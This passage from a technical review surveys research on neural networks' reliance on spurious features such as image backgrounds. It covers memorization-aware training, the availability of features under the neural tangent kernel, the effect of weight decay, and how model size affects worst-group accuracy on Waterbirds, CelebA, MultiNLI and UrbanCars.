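Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions for examples that a network has not been trained on:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on each, in a way that encourages both to rely on the spurious feature.
2. Let each network predict the labels of the half it has not seen.
3. Adjust these probabilities for how often such predictions are correct.
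4. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of the adjusted probabilities to its class scores before computing the loss.

Suppose the adjusted probability of the correct label is 0.9 for a waterbird on water and 0.1 for a waterbird on land. If the new network's own scores are zero, the loss is 0.11 for the first image and 2.30 for the second. The new network has little left to learn from the first image, because the spurious feature already accounts for that image, but it can fit the second only by using something that the two earlier networks missed.

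The researchers tested MAT on the two image datasets and on two text datasets, MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (toxic comments). No method in this table used group labels for training, but both used them to choose the final model:

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | MAT: average accuracy | MAT: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
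| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

The gains are large on the image datasets, but they don't prove that MAT works by preventing memorization. Two other methods did slightly better on Waterbirds. MAT was also compared with an existing method that uses the same mistakes on held-out data to identify groups. When no group labels were available, even for choosing the model, that method came within about one point of MAT on three datasets and beat it by four points on CivilComments.

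The researchers also gathered more direct evidence about the mechanism by estimating how much the network's confidence in each training image depended on having that image in the training set. In ordinary training on Waterbirds, this dependence was higher for the minority groups. With MAT, it was lower overall and similar for majority and minority groups.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the memorized exceptions inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels, chosen by the size of their weights or gradients, changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 in the majority groups, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. The paper concludes that a few channels memorize the minority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar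 result for CelebA, where changing a network's answer took fewer neurons for a minority example than for a majority example.

A simpler possible explanation for both findings is that the network is unsure about the minority images, so almost any disturbance changes more of its answers on them. The network in You et al. also had training accuracies of only 48% and 70% in the two minority groups, so it had failed to memorize many of the exceptions. Its test accuracies were 12 to 13 points lower, which suggests some memorization, but most of the error rate on new exceptions was already present on the training set. For this network, reliance on the background explains more of the failure than memorization does.

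### Predictivity and availability

The calculation with 100 examples depended on the spurious input being five times as large as the core input. This size difference made the spurious input more available, though it was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to derive how a network with one hidden layer trades a feature's availability against its predictivity. Suppose a feature has amplitude a and predicts a fraction ρ of the labels correctly, and let m be the z-score below which a fraction ρ of a normal distribution lies. With ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · m. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to m = 1.28 and m = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplitude is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. With linear units, amplitude does not affect this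 sensitivity. The derivation approximates the kernel and assumes that the features vary little within each class, so 1.24 is only a rough guide.

A feature's availability in an image depends partly on its area. In one experiment, the colour of a circle encoded one feature and the colour of a square encoded another. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was the poorer predictor. On bird photographs, the network was much more sensitive to the background than the optimal classifier was, although the bird predicted 99% of the labels. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour made the network more accurate on images where bird and background disagreed.

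In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) report a similar effect in pretrained ImageNet models. Most of the models relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. The same model can therefore rely on the object in one photograph and on the background in another.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect availability to the order of learning. In a linear network whose data form clusters, the researchers show that directions shared by large clusters have large eigenvalues in the neural tangent kernel, so the network learns a feature common to most of the training set early. They also calculate its influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on the direction of a cluster with share π of the data is

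π / (V + π),

where V is the average variance within clusters. For V = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. For V = 0.001 the weights are nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.990. The scatter within clusters thus preserves the advantage of the dominant feature even after long training.

This is compatible with the finding that linear networks have no availability bias. Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit to the biased training data, whereas Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier. A network can have no excess reliance by that measure and still fail when the correlation disappears. The two papers identify different reasons for failure, one in the data and one in the nonlinear network.

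Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels suggested by the shortcut aligned better with the large eigenvalues than the true labels did. They had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result shows that a preference they had already identified goes with high availability, but it doesn't test whether availability can predict a preference in advance.

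### How regularization spreads weight to a spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate how much a model relies on spurious features when the data contain no exceptions to memorize. Each input has a core half, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious half, which is only correlated with the core half. They measure reliance by replacing the core half of an example with one from an unrelated example and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious half.

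For linear regression with a weight decay penalty λ, and with many inputs and examples, this covariance is close to

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ.

Here θ contains the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, P keeps only the spurious half, and τ is a number that increases with λ. The formula becomes simpler if all inputs have variance 1 and each core input has correlation α with one spurious input and none with the others:

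C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

With α = 0.8, C is 0 at τ = 0, 0.11 at τ = 0.1, 0.20 at τ = 0.6 and 0.05 at τ = 10. Without a penalty and with more examples than inputs, regression can separate the core inputs from the spurious ones. Under a moderate penalty, spreading weight over both is penalized less than putting a large weight on the core inputs. A very strong penalty shrinks all weights, which brings C back down but also makes the model worse at predicting anything.

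Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on data from the same source therefore selects a model that relies somewhat on the spurious inputs. This reliance is reasonable for that source, where those inputs carry information about the label, but it makes predictions worse when the correlation no longer holds.

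To study overparameterization, they add a hidden layer of p units with fixed random weights and train only the output layer. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, the network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

λ′ = (2d / μ₁²) · (μ̃² / n + λ / p),

where 2d is the number of inputs, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even with λ = 0 the effective penalty is positive, so a very wide network behaves as if it were regularized and picks up the spurious inputs. But the term that remains does not contain p. Once the network is very wide, making it wider adds nothing to its spurious reliance, while more data or a more nearly linear activation function reduces it. In their simulation, reliance without weight decay was clearly positive for a standard activation function and close to zero for a nearly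 linear one.

Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large networks, which seems to conflict with this analysis. The results probably differ because Sagawa and colleagues upweighted the exceptions, while Bombari and Mondelli's regression gives them no extra weight. When exceptions count heavily and regularization keeps the network from memorizing them, the network has to learn a feature that works for them too.

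### When a larger network does better

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training, without upweighting, and varied the width and depth of image and language models on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Models trained from scratch stayed about the same, while larger pretrained models improved on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. These results agree with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who saw no effect of size without upweighting.

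The experiments suggest that increasing a network's size lowers worst-group accuracy when training upweights a small group and continues until the network has memorized it, if the spurious feature is cleaner or easier to extract than the core feature. In ordinary training from scratch, size has little effect on worst-group accuracy. Increasing size tends to help when the groups are balanced, or when pretraining has already made the core feature easy to extract.

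In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models after balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable balancing method. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing the smaller class more often or upweighting it worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. The researchers attribute this collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples in the smaller class.

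Discarding examples from the larger class avoided this on CelebA, where it kept all the blond men. It did harm on Waterbirds because it removed most of the landbirds on water, which were already rare. Combining the two methods, by discarding some examples and then showing the smaller class more often, worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Retraining only a network's final layer is a popular remedy for reliance on spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the improvement mainly to better balance between groups in the retraining data. If so, the earlier layers already contained the intended feature.

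Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) conclude in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of data but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias could give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it. The improvement that Pham and colleagues saw on Waterbirds is an exception to this rule, or perhaps a sign that larger pretrained models represent birds well enough to rely less on the background.

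The largest recent comparison covers 194 models of the same kind as CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested them without any fine-tuning on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of city and country cars, in which both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong answer. The rank correlations with accuracy (worst-group accuracy for the last two) were:

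| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so the researchers also compared models from the same family with the same training data, resolution and patch size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%, then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. The results vary so much that the average is only weak evidence that size does harm, but they do count against a reliable benefit.

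Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the second object agreed with the car, and 0.16 when both disagreed. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

Data quality also seems to matter. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two sets of models also differed in architecture.

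Larger language models show no clear advantage either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after further training on data with spurious correlations. On one instruction-following task with the stronger of two levels of correlation, the smallest model was the most accurate under two training methods, and the largest was the most accurate under a third method.
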